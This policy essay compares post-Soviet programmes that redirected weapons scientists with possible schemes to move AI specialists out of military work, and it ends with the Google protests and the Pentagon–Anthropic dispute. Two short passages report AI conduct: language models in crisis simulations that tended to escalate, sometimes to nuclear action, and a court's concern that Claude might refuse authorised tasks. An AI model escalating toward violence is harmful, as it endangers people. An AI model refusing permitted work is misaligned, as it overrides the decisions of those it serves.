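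Physics Today's *US Research Grants Are Critical to Former Soviet Weapons Scientists* (2003) reports that companies held back from investing because they feared expropriation and the theft of their ideas. Visitors to a closed city had to apply 45 days in advance and could still be refused entry, so investors could not be sure of seeing what their money had bought. In 1999 GAO found that less than 40% of the Energy Department's project money was going to institutes in the former Soviet Union, and that most of it was going to American laboratories. The department later required projects to send at least 65% of their money abroad. The Nuclear Cities Initiative closed in 2006, when its agreement with Russia expired.

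In 2004 the Energy Department extended its partnership programme to Iraq, where an American-led invasion had overthrown the government, and to Libya, which had agreed to give up its weapons programmes. The concern was again that unemployed specialists might help another state. GAO criticised the department for expanding the programme without a clear mandate from Congress or a plan for ending the work in Russia. Weiner describes joint research in these newer programmes mainly as a way to encourage transparency or start a dialogue, a more modest aim than giving each scientist a new career.

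### What the official reviews found

Early outside reviews of ISTC were largely favourable. GAO reported in 1995 that the centre had made a good start. The US National Research Council published its assessment in 1996, after its committee had visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. The committee found that ISTC had paid part of the salaries of about 12,500 people by March 1996, and it considered their research serious and useful. At Arzamas-16, Russia's other nuclear weapons design laboratory, about 50 projects supported some 1,200 scientists for roughly half of their time. The committee concluded that ISTC had met its main objective of offering weapons scientists civilian work, and that this had helped reduce the risk of proliferation.

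The visits are reasonable evidence for the conclusion about work, but much weaker evidence that the risk fell, because the committee visited institutes that already had grants and did not compare them with others. Scientists who depended on the money also had good reason to praise the programme. The committee believed that controls on movement had reduced the risk at Arzamas-16, which makes it harder to attribute any reduction there to the grants.

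The committee was more critical of ISTC's reach. Only 7% of the funded scientists had a background in chemical or biological weapons, which it considered too few given the threat. At a former biological weapons institute in Obolensk, near Moscow, half of the 1990 staff had left, including many of the best scientists. Nobody there could or would say where they were, though nothing suggested that they had gone to hostile states. The committee also heard complaints that American collaborators put their names to proposals and then did little. This mattered because the committee expected contact with Western colleagues to make scientists less willing to accept offers from elsewhere.

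GAO's 2001 review looked at how the State Department chose and monitored projects at both centres. The auditors examined 35 projects at nine institutes, worth $7.4 million, and found that the centres were following their own procedures. They also used the centres' payment records to count how many senior scientists worked on American-funded projects. About 6,500 did so in 2000, or between 9% and 22% of all senior scientists, depending on which estimate of the total is used. About 9,700 had done so since 1994. The State Department replied that all funders together had probably reached about half of the senior scientists, but it based this on anecdotal evidence.

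Most of these people spent only a small part of the year on the projects.

| Days on American-funded projects in 2000 | Senior scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 3,156 | 48% |
| 51 to 100 | 1,773 | 27% |
| 101 to 150 | 961 | 15% |
| 151 to 200 | 447 | 7% |
| More than 200 | 207 | 3% |

If each scientist worked about the midpoint of his or her band, the 6,544 together did the work of roughly 2,000 full-time staff. Part-time work does not by itself mean that the programme failed, since 50 days at $20 a day paid $1,000, as much as an average Russian worker earned in 250 days. But it left most of the scientists more than half of the working year for other research, which GAO said the State Department had no formal way to monitor.

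GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) covers the Energy Department's partnership programme, not the science centres' own grants, although the centres handled some of the department's payments. The department said it had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO selected 207 of the programme's 929 projects and could obtain or reconstruct payment records for 97 of them, which involved about 6,450 people. More than half of these people had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 970 were born in 1970 or later, so they were too young to have worked on the Soviet programmes.

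GAO did not choose the projects at random, so the share may differ across the whole programme. It also relied on what people wrote on their payment forms, and some may have preferred not to mention weapons work. A research team can also reasonably include people without a weapons background. Alessi and Lehman say ISTC welcomed such people when they helped weapons scientists move into an unfamiliar field. However, Congress had specifically barred the partnership programme from using money made available after fiscal year 1999 to supplement the income of scientists who had never worked on such weapons or the missiles that carry them.

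The department's job figures were no more reliable. It claimed that the programme had helped to create 2,790 lasting private-sector jobs, but it hadn't checked the numbers that companies and institutes gave it. It reported 350 jobs at one Russian institute, whose officials knew of only 160, most of them part-time. GAO also found 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department judged no longer needed American help. A senior official of Russia's atomic energy agency told the auditors that the programme was no longer relevant, because the economy was strong and the scientists no longer posed a proliferation risk.

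Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency agreed it needed better records of weapons experience and jobs, but disputed that the programme itself needed reassessing. Better records would have shown whom the programme paid, but not whether those people would otherwise have sold their knowledge, which Congress funded the programme to prevent.

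### Two studies with comparison groups

Judging a grant's effect requires comparing the people who received it with similar people who did not. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, made this comparison by surveying 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. Ball and Gerber asked them, among other things, whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

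About a fifth said that they would. In a lecture on the results, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Deborah Ball gave the figures as 21% overall, 12% among scientists who had received Western grants, and 25% among the rest. Equal-sized groups with those rates would average 18.5%, so the figures probably do not all come from the same calculation. The gap between grant holders and others is much larger than this discrepancy.

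The grants may still not have caused the gap. Reviewers chose scientists with good proposals and foreign contacts, who may already have had better prospects in Russia or the West. People who dislike the idea of working for North Korea may also be more likely to apply for Western money. The study's summary, also titled *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that scientists who had received only Russian grants were no less willing to go than others. If the gap reflected only a talent for winning grants, these scientists should have been less willing too. But Russian and Western grants probably went to different kinds of scientists, so the comparison does not rule out selection.

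Someone who depends on Western money might also hesitate to tell researchers that he would work for Iran. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey to find out whether its support for Russian science was working, and Ball worked at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but grant holders had more reason than others to give the answer a Western funder would like.

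The survey also left out the designers at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, who had caused the greatest fear, because Russia's atomic energy ministry did not allow the researchers into its institutes. Among the scientists surveyed, those who had done weapons-related research were as willing to go as the others. Older scientists, women, and those who lived in or near Moscow were less willing.

The difference by age complicates the complaint that programmes spent too much on the young. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper on the same survey, also found that younger scientists were more likely to put individual interests before social responsibility. A scientist born after 1970 may therefore have been more open to an offer from abroad than an older colleague, but with less weapons knowledge to offer. To reduce risk, a programme would have had to weigh how willing scientists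 were to accept such offers against how much they knew, and none of the reviews measured both for the same people.

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) has a stronger design but covers a different programme. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced a foundation to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. It soon began giving emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary at the time. Some scientists Ganguli interviewed remembered earning as little as $7 a month. More than 28,000 people received a grant, or more than 26,000 according to the 2011 working paper, so these grants cost only about $14 million. They also reached scientists in 1993, before ISTC had funded any projects.

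The foundation wanted to pay quickly, so it used a simple rule. Anyone who applied with at least three publications in leading journals since 1988 received the money, provided they met a few other conditions, such as having earned no more than $1,000 in 1992. A scientist with two publications got nothing. These two groups should be much alike apart from the grant, so Ganguli could compare what happened to them afterwards. This is a regression discontinuity design. She also compared how each group's output changed over time:

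effect = (change for scientists just above the cutoff) − (change for scientists just below it)

Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff, made them more likely to stay in science and had lasting effects. This increase is relative to what they would have published without a grant, so their output could still have fallen over time. For example, if scientists on both sides of the cutoff published one paper a year before the grants, and afterwards those just above it published 0.8 and those just below it 0.4, the grant would have added 0.4 papers a year and doubled output, even though both groups published less than before.

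Publications come in whole numbers, so the two groups always differ by at least one paper, and the scientists with three may be slightly more productive or better connected. Comparing changes over time partly corrects for this, but not for a difference that would have grown during the crisis anyway. The result also applies only near the cutoff, so it does not show what $500 did for a leading physicist with 20 papers, who might have found other support.

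The effects on emigration were mixed. The working paper *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) found that the $500 grant apparently prevented emigration among scientists in Moscow but not elsewhere, while it kept people in science mainly outside Moscow. A further $1,000, which the best-rated scientists shared with their research teams, seems to have made it easier to leave, probably because it kept them productive enough to interest employers abroad.

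Most scientists who emigrated went to countries such as the United States, Israel and Germany, so even a clear effect on emigration would be weak evidence of an effect on proliferation. The Soros grants went to basic scientists, regardless of any connection with weapons. Ganguli's study shows that a small sum can keep people in research when their salaries have collapsed. Ball and Gerber's study shows that scientists with Western grants were less likely to say they would work for hostile states. Neither study measured transfers of weapons knowledge, so the programmes' effect on such transfers remains unknown.

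### Did the grants subsidise weapons work?

Some members of Congress feared that the money was helping Russia to maintain its weapons institutes. The fear had some basis, because the contracts allowed scientists to keep working for their institutes when they were not busy with a project, and in Russia this could include nuclear weapons research. In 1995 American newspapers, drawing on a draft GAO report, suggested that the United States might be paying for such work. GAO did not say this in its final report, but it did note that scientists might divide their time between civilian projects and weapons.

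Paying scientists directly kept directors from taking their wages, but if a grant paid half of a designer's income, the institute or the ministry could still spend less on salaries and more on something else. Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Physics Today that the nuclear cities moved some of the people they could not pay onto the grants, which reduced the load on the Russian budget. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, accepted that it was fair to call the science centres a welfare programme, but still considered them critically important.

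The 2007 review gave the critics a stronger case. Officials at 10 Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that the Energy Department's money helped them to keep their facilities running and to recruit and retain younger scientists who might otherwise have emigrated to the West. John Dingell, who chaired a committee of the House of Representatives, responded that the programme might have "perversely funded a younger generation" of Russian weapons scientists, according to Bellona (2008). Critics also pointed to the department's funding of institutes that were working on Iran's Bushehr nuclear power station. Some claimed that the United States was paying for an Iranian weapons programme, a claim Weiner calls inaccurate.

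ISTC's officials replied that the centre had never tried to stop all weapons research in Russia. It wanted to give scientists enough civilian work and income that they would not need to sell their knowledge. The National Research Council's committee thought it was desirable to pay for about half of a scientist's time, and found no evidence that the grants had supported military work. But such evidence would have been hard to find, since the centre's auditors could not examine the scientists' other work or trace what an institute did with the money it saved on salaries.

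Defenders also valued the access that came with the money. Foreign specialists could visit laboratories that had been closed to them, talk to the staff and learn something about the work done there. Scientists who had never left their closed cities travelled to conferences and met Western colleagues. The Energy Department came to justify its programme partly by arguing that it helped the United States understand the Russian nuclear complex. That argument could also make Russian security officials suspicious. Several American programmes asked separately to visit the same sites, and when the promised jobs failed to appear, some Russians concluded that the visitors had come to spy.

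How much the subsidy matters depends on which danger the programme was supposed to reduce. If the danger was that a bomb designer would leave for Iran, a grant that kept him at Arzamas-16 was useful even if he spent the rest of the year on Russian warheads, because Russia already had the bomb. Someone more worried about Russia's own arsenal would see the same grant as a subsidy for weapons work. Congress made a similar distinction. It barred the Energy Department's programme from paying scientists still working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them, but did not extend the ban to those still working on nuclear weapons.

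The argument that Russia already had the capability fails for biological weapons, because an international convention bans them altogether. Access to laboratories also helps less, because offensive and defensive research are almost indistinguishable until the last stages of making a weapon, according to the National Research Council. A visitor could watch a scientist work on a dangerous microbe and still not know what the work was for.

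## Whether redirection can work for AI specialists

The science centres of the 1990s paid people who had lost most of their income, who worked at known institutes and whose government had agreed to the payments. Few AI specialists are in that position. Anyone who wants to move them from military to civilian work has to offer more than a modest wage, often while the specialists' own government is trying to recruit them.

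### How AI differs from the post-Soviet case

Pay is the most obvious difference. In 1993 a few hundred dollars was enough to help keep a former Soviet scientist in research. Experienced AI researchers at large American companies often earn several hundred thousand dollars a year, and some earn millions, so an ordinary research grant wouldn't change what they do. It might still matter to a doctoral student, or to an engineer in a country under sanctions.

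The grants also addressed the danger that unpaid scientists would sell their knowledge because they had no other way to make a living. AI specialists who work on military systems have usually had civilian options, or work for a company that took on a military contract after they joined. More civilian jobs would do little to change the mind of someone who finds the military work interesting or believes in it.

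The home state's consent would also be harder to get. Russia accepted the science centre when it could not pay its scientists, and left after its economy recovered. Governments now want more military AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, describes an "AI-First" strategy at the Pentagon that treats adoption as a race. According to *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, China's armed forces have been looking to build language models into their command and intelligence systems. Neither government is likely to let a foreign programme pay its specialists to leave military work. However, where people can change jobs freely, a foundation or a company can hire them without asking the state.

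Western funders could at least list the Soviet institutes and send auditors to them, but knowing where an institute was did not always tell them what its work was for. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (2026), a study of the nuclear research town of Dubna, argues that the boundaries between universities, arms makers and security agencies became increasingly porous after 1991. Many institutes could also manufacture specialised equipment, including technology for the arms industry.

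AI specialists who do military work are even harder to identify. Private companies do most AI research, and Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that advances can come from small laboratories and computing clusters, while nuclear weapons need large physical plants. The biggest data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector who finds one still doesn't know which of the company's engineers work for a military customer.

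The overlap between civilian and military skills is a problem even for a programme that attracts the right people. *A farewell to particles* (2023), a Russian physicist's look back at the 1990s, largely credits US Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton with the survival of Russia's nuclear weapons centres. That is one person's judgement, but it fits what institute directors told American auditors about using the money to keep their laboratories running. An AI specialist in a civilian job stays in practice and could return to military work within weeks.

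Specialists who move to civilian work may still contribute to military AI without returning to military work, since defence contractors also build on commercial models, as Fujimoto and Benz note. A researcher who leaves a drone company to improve a general-purpose model may therefore contribute more to military AI than before. Civilian work further from the leading models, such as building AI to read medical scans, carries less of this risk. It also lets specialised knowledge go out of date, since a lead in AI usually lasts only months, but ambitious researchers may refuse such work because they don't want to fall behind.

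### What a programme would achieve and cost

The number of participants says little about a programme's effect. A rough estimate needs three more quantities:

people removed from military work = *N* × *c* × *p* × (1 − *r*)

Here *N* is the number of participants, *c* is the share with skills that a military programme critically needs, *p* is the chance that someone with those skills would otherwise do military work, and *r* is the share of leavers whom the military employer replaces with someone equally good.

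Suppose a programme supports 1,000 people, and *c* is 0.4, *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5. Then 400 participants have critical skills, and 80 of them would otherwise have done military work. The employer replaces half of those 80, so the programme removes a net 40 people from military work. These values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI specialists.

At $10,000 per participant, the programme costs $10 million, or $250,000 for each person removed. If it has to pay an AI salary, which I assume is a round $500,000 a year, it costs $500 million a year, or $12.5 million for each person removed. With these values, the cost per person removed is 25 times the payment per participant, whatever the payment is.

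| Values | People removed | Cost per person at $10,000 | Cost per person at $500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | $250,000 | $12.5 million |
| Only people with critical skills take part (*c* = 1) | 100 | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Few would have done military work (*p* = 0.05) | 10 | $1 million | $50 million |
| The employer replaces most of them (*r* = 0.9) | 8 | $1.25 million | $62.5 million |
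| The employer replaces few of them (*r* = 0.1) | 72 | $139,000 | $6.9 million |

A programme has the most control over *c*, because it can choose its participants. The American partnership programme chose its participants badly, as GAO's check of its payment records showed. Raising *c* is harder in AI because no weapons institute certifies who has the critical skills.

The closest evidence for *p* comes from Ball and Gerber's survey, in which scientists with Western grants were 13 percentage points less likely than those without to say they would consider working in a hostile state. Using that difference as the value of *p* reduces the result from 40 people to 26. But being willing to consider an offer is much weaker than deciding to accept one, and the grants may not have caused the difference.

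The value of *r* depends on how rare the skills are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the number of people critical to the most advanced models is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. A military employer can probably replace an ordinary machine-learning engineer from among those 70,000, but might wait years to replace someone from the smallest group. People in the smallest group also already have the best civilian offers, so a programme would pay the most for people who may never have been likely to do military work.

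The formula's assumption that every participant stops military work completely is optimistic. The science centres' grants usually covered only part of a scientist's year. If the 40 participants gave up only half of their military work, the military would lose the equivalent of 20 full-time staff.

The salary figure, however, overstates the cost if participants do useful work. A hospital or drug company that hires an AI specialist gets work in return for the salary, so the programme may need to pay only the difference between that salary and the best military offer. If that offer is a government post, there may be no difference to pay, and the specialist may well have chosen the civilian job without help.

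### Funding, university rules and visas

For university researchers, computing power may be a better incentive than money. *AI Forge* (Almeida, 2026), a post on a grant-services website, notes that the leading companies control the models and computing power that much AI research depends on. A public computing centre could offer both on condition that researchers use them for civilian projects. It could withdraw access from anyone who broke the condition, which is easier than recovering a salary. But usage records would reveal the size of a training run more readily than its purpose, and a program trained to recognise vehicles for an approved civilian project may later be used in a military drone.

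Fellowships suit people at the start of their careers, who cost less and have not yet chosen an employer. But a two-year fellowship has the same weakness as a science centre grant: a military employer can recruit the holder when the funding ends. To measure a fellowship's effect, a funder would therefore need to track where its holders work several years later, not just count the awards it has made.

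Some universities refuse all military research. The University of Bremen adopted a "civil clause", a commitment to research for civilian purposes only, in 1986, and dozens of other German universities have since done the same. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, rejected military research in 1950 and 1967 and reaffirmed its position in 2017. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, initially required its projects to focus exclusively on civil applications.

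These rules cost almost nothing and give researchers a place to work where no one will assign them to a military project. They partly address Simmons-Edler and colleagues' complaint that military programmes recruit academics without a clear way to opt out. But a civil clause covers only the university's projects, so a professor may still be able to advise an arms company privately or leave to join one. The clause also can't stop an army from using a published method. Such rules may reduce *p* for people who would have ended up in military work through their department, but do little to reduce it for those who seek out that work.

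Political support for the rules is weakening. Bavaria banned civil clauses at its state universities in 2024, and the European Commission proposed in 2025 to open part of Horizon Europe to companies with dual-use products. In the United States, Almeida describes AI Forge, a joint initiative of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, as a direct route from university laboratories to national security research. The website that published this description has an interest in making a funding opportunity sound important. But the research includes ways to understand and control AI models, which civilian users need as much as armies do, so it would be hard to decide whether a civil clause allows it.

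A government can also offer visas to specialists from a state that is building up its armed forces. The United States' Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 made up to 750 visas available to scientists with expertise in weapons or other high technology. In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Biden administration asked Congress to let Russians with advanced degrees in fields such as AI apply for work visas without an employer's sponsorship. Congress did not adopt the proposal. Visas cost the host country little because employers pay the specialists' salaries. The specialist's home state doesn't have to agree unless it controls who may leave.

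The American job schemes in Russia fell short partly because few companies would invest there. AI specialists leaving a closed military programme need a different kind of help. They have many more potential employers, but may be unable to show them any publications or code. An agency could help by quickly checking which parts of their work they may describe. A delay could let other military projects, which need no such explanation, hire them first.

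### Russian software developers after February 2022

The departure of software developers from Russia is the best-measured recent case of technical specialists leaving a state at war, though no redirection programme caused it. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) tracked it using GitHub, a website where programmers share code and many give their location. He took an existing survey of very active developers from February 2021, a year before the invasion of Ukraine, and checked their profiles again in June and November 2022. For comparison, he did the same for ten other countries in the region, including Poland, Romania and Estonia.

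| Status in November 2022 | Russia | Comparison countries |
|---|---|---|
| Listed a new country | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Removed or obscured location | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| Deleted profile | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Total | 27.8% | 7.8% |

The survey had located 15,543 developers in Russia. If 2.8% of them would have moved anyway, about 1,300 more than usual listed a new country. Many of those who removed their location may have left too, but others probably stayed and removed it because a Russian address put off foreign clients. Wachs therefore gives a wide range, estimating that 11% to 30% of active developers left Russia and Belarus. The Russian state estimated that up to 10% of all IT specialists had left by December 2022.

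Those who left were more productive and better connected than those who stayed. They averaged 418 code contributions in 2019 and 2020, against 301 for the others. They had an average of 3.6 collaborators in Russia, against 1.4, and about 43% had worked with developers abroad, against 24%. When Wachs removed them from his map of who worked with whom, the Russian network broke up more than when he removed the same number of developers at random. Their departure therefore probably hurt Russian software more than losing the same number of typical developers would have.

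They scattered widely. The United States received the most, 12% of those whose destination was known, followed by Germany and Georgia. In Georgia, arrivals from Russia and Belarus nearly doubled the number of active developers. About 11.5% went to a country where they already had a collaborator, far more than the 0.4% Wachs would expect if destinations were random, but most had no collaborator where they went.

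Developers reported their own locations, and Wachs could not check them. Some may have moved between February 2021 and the invasion, although the rise from 7.4% in June 2022 to 11.1% in November, after Russia had begun to call up reservists, suggests that the war was a major cause. Wachs lists sanctions, opposition to the war and fear of conscription among the likely motives. A host country can't create these motives, so the case is better evidence of how many people may leave when conditions at home get worse than of how many more would leave if offered a visa.

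The data also cover software developers in general and do not record who did military work. Even with the illustrative values used above, 1,300 extra departures would remove only 52 people from military work. The true share with critical military skills was probably much lower than 0.4, since Wachs selected people for their activity in public software projects. But he expects the people who left to be slow to replace, because the work requires long training. Russia offered IT workers and companies tax breaks and other benefits to stay, which shows how a state can respond when specialists leave without its consent.

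Support for Ukrainian specialists has had nearly the opposite purpose, which is to keep them employed in their own country. The science centre in Ukraine still funds civilian research by people with dual-use expertise, though its totals don't show how much has gone to AI specialists. The Ukrainian government wants its engineers to work on defence, and in 2023 it set up Brave1, which gives grants to developers of military technology. Ukraine's Western supporters also have little reason to pay its drone engineers to move to civilian work.

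Few Ukrainian developers had left by late 2022. Only 4.2% listed a new country, not much above the regional norm. Wachs suggests this was because young men were banned from leaving or because many developers wanted to help defend the country.

### Researchers displaced by an international limit on AI

An international agreement to limit AI would recreate some of the conditions of 1991. Researchers would lose their work at short notice, their governments would have consented, and outsiders would know which companies had employed them. The most detailed example is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

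The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed. It would also prohibit some research, including work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite ISTC as a precedent for monitoring where researchers work and as an example of the potential of incentives for experts who lose their jobs because of the treaty.

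They do not specify who would employ these experts, for how long or at what pay. The treaty text is much more specific about controls. It provides for interviews with researchers, penalties for banned work, and protection and asylum for people who report violations. *Article IX*, a version of the research clause on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have inspectors monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

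Other proposals address income more broadly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the group's scenario, called Plan A, governments pay all citizens a dividend because AI has taken most jobs, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about it. The dividend would give displaced AI researchers no more support than other displaced workers, and no reason to avoid banned work. No one appears to have worked out an employment scheme yet for researchers who lose their jobs because of an AI treaty.

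Large states could afford the programme. Paying 5,000 researchers $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, and the programme could probably pay less, because the treaty would end the jobs that now set salaries. The draft also permits and encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, so many researchers would find civilian work without help. The programme could concentrate on those who did not, especially the few hundred who would be most valuable to a secret project.

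The draft treaty restricts research that leads towards superintelligence, but it would apparently still allow a model that only picks out targets. Armed forces could then hire some of the researchers whom the treaty had put out of work. A state that also wanted less military AI would have to write that into the treaty or make sure that civilian employers offered more than the armed forces did.

It is also unclear how long the jobs would have to last. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) found that none of the treaties he examined on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment set specific conditions for ending altogether. He recommends an initial fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when states could relax the limits. Under his proposal, a state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He warns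 that developers who expect a limit to expire could use the time to prepare for a faster restart. A civilian programme that kept a company's research team together would help them prepare, much as foreign grants helped Russia's weapons laboratories to survive.

### Less military AI, or an advantage for a rival

Whether moving people out of military AI is desirable depends on what one fears most. Supporters of less military AI can point to experiments, described by Fujimoto and Benz, in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. Those models are now out of date and simulations differ from real wars, but if present systems also tend to escalate, armed forces that adopt them more slowly may lose little. Participants in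 the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable also said that slow human decisions can help to calm a nuclear crisis.

The usual objection is that a rival will not slow down too. If American specialists leave military projects and Chinese specialists do not, China gains even though there is less military AI overall. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument about AI development in general, that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors. Scher and colleagues accept part of the objection. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, and Finke likewise assumes an American lead of about seven months.

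These estimates are for a complete halt in the most advanced research. Taking 40 people out of military projects is a far smaller step, and nobody can confidently estimate its effect on the lead in months. An army's strength also depends on how quickly it buys, tests and learns to use AI, and on its access to commercial models. The objection is strongest for the few specialists a military programme could not replace, but they are also the only ones whose departure would achieve much.

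The objection also applies only when a state redirects its own specialists. Paying a rival's specialists to do civilian work, or giving them visas, weakens the rival and may strengthen the host. A government can therefore oppose redirection at home and favour it abroad without contradicting itself. Western governments did much the same in the 1990s, when they paid Russian weapons designers to do civilian work and kept their own working on weapons.

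People who want less military AI on all sides usually answer that states should act together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan that relies on the United States and China regulating AI jointly, because American analysts expect China to continue if the United States stops alone. Each side would need to know that the other was complying. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile to distinguish a banned type from a permitted one that looked the same. No instrument can detect whether a group of programmers is working for a hospital or an army, so a promise to redirect people would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles or large data centres.

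Meanwhile, states are recruiting AI specialists, partly for military reasons such as faster intelligence analysis, support for cyber operations and fear of falling behind. They also have civilian reasons. Participants in the same roundtable complained that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules for them, and people who have built such models could help.

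In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) proposes that Congress fund a federal Tech Force, create a part-time reserve for it and let agencies hire highly qualified AI experts under special rules. He argues that pay caps, slow hiring and the obligation to sell certain investments make the government uncompetitive as an employer. The America First Policy Institute, which published his proposals, also blames diversity policies and the low prestige of government jobs. The proposals cover the whole federal government, so many of the recruits would do civilian work. But the same obstacles also keep some specialists out of military posts without anyone having to pay them to stay away. If Congress removed these obstacles, more specialists would probably take such posts, and a redirection programme would have to outbid a better-paying military employer for each one.

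## AI workers who refuse or leave military work

AI specialists can also leave military work without a state programme. Some ask for a different project, some try to change their employer's policy, and others resign. This costs governments nothing, but the specialists may lose pay or damage their careers. Their employer can also often give the work to someone else. Google's staff pressured the company into leaving a military project in 2018 but failed to stop a broader agreement in 2026.

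### What staff can do

| Action | Cost to the worker | Pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out of a project | Small if the manager agrees, though it may slow a promotion | Low, unless nobody else can do the work |
| Moving to another team | Time spent learning new work | Low, though the old team loses experience |
| Signing a petition | Small for one name among thousands, larger for organisers | Bad publicity, and a warning that people may leave |
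| Making demands through a union | Time, and possible conflict with managers | Negotiations, and the threat of a strike |
| Resigning | Salary and any shares not yet earned | Depends on how hard the person is to replace |
| Choosing another employer from the start | The difference between the two offers | Fewer good applicants |

Opting out works best when the military work is a separate project. It does little for someone who works on a general-purpose model that the armed forces also use. Even specialists far from military projects may feel involved. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, first worked there on systems for routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped work for a time after Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon,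 using sick leave and holiday.

René Mayrhofer, a security director for Google's Android phone software, could separate himself from the work more easily. When he resigned, he immediately gave up any AI work that might fall under the agreement, but he stayed until the end of August to hand over his other projects, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026).

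Workers who protest openly can put their jobs at risk. One AI engineer handed out flyers at DeepMind's London offices about Google's work for Israel and urged colleagues to join a union. He says Google unfairly dismissed him, while Google concluded after meetings with his manager that he had resigned. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal* notes that DeepMind disputes his account. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation if they spoke. It also reports Google's reply that its policies forbid retaliation and that staff have special channels for raising concerns.

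### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help find targets. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes how Google's leaders first defended the contract and then decided not to renew it. Google also promised, in a set of published principles, not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who resigned in 2026, says these principles led Google to withdraw from bidding for a $10 billion contract later in 2018.

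Maven continued after the protest. Google's engineers stopped working on it, but the Pentagon found others, and the software company Palantir now supplies a Maven system that helps military staff identify possible targets. The protest's effect on who did the work is clearer than its effect on how much work was done.

Later protests achieved less. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter calling for an end to Google's military contracts and a review of how military customers used DeepMind's technology. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that Google took no decisive action. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position. She added that after 2018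 Google closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made it harder to organise.

### The Pentagon's new terms

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts that allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which already had a contract worth up to $200 million, wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces use technology they have bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

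Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had no sound reason to fear sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

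The second case concerned a separate designation under a different rule. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

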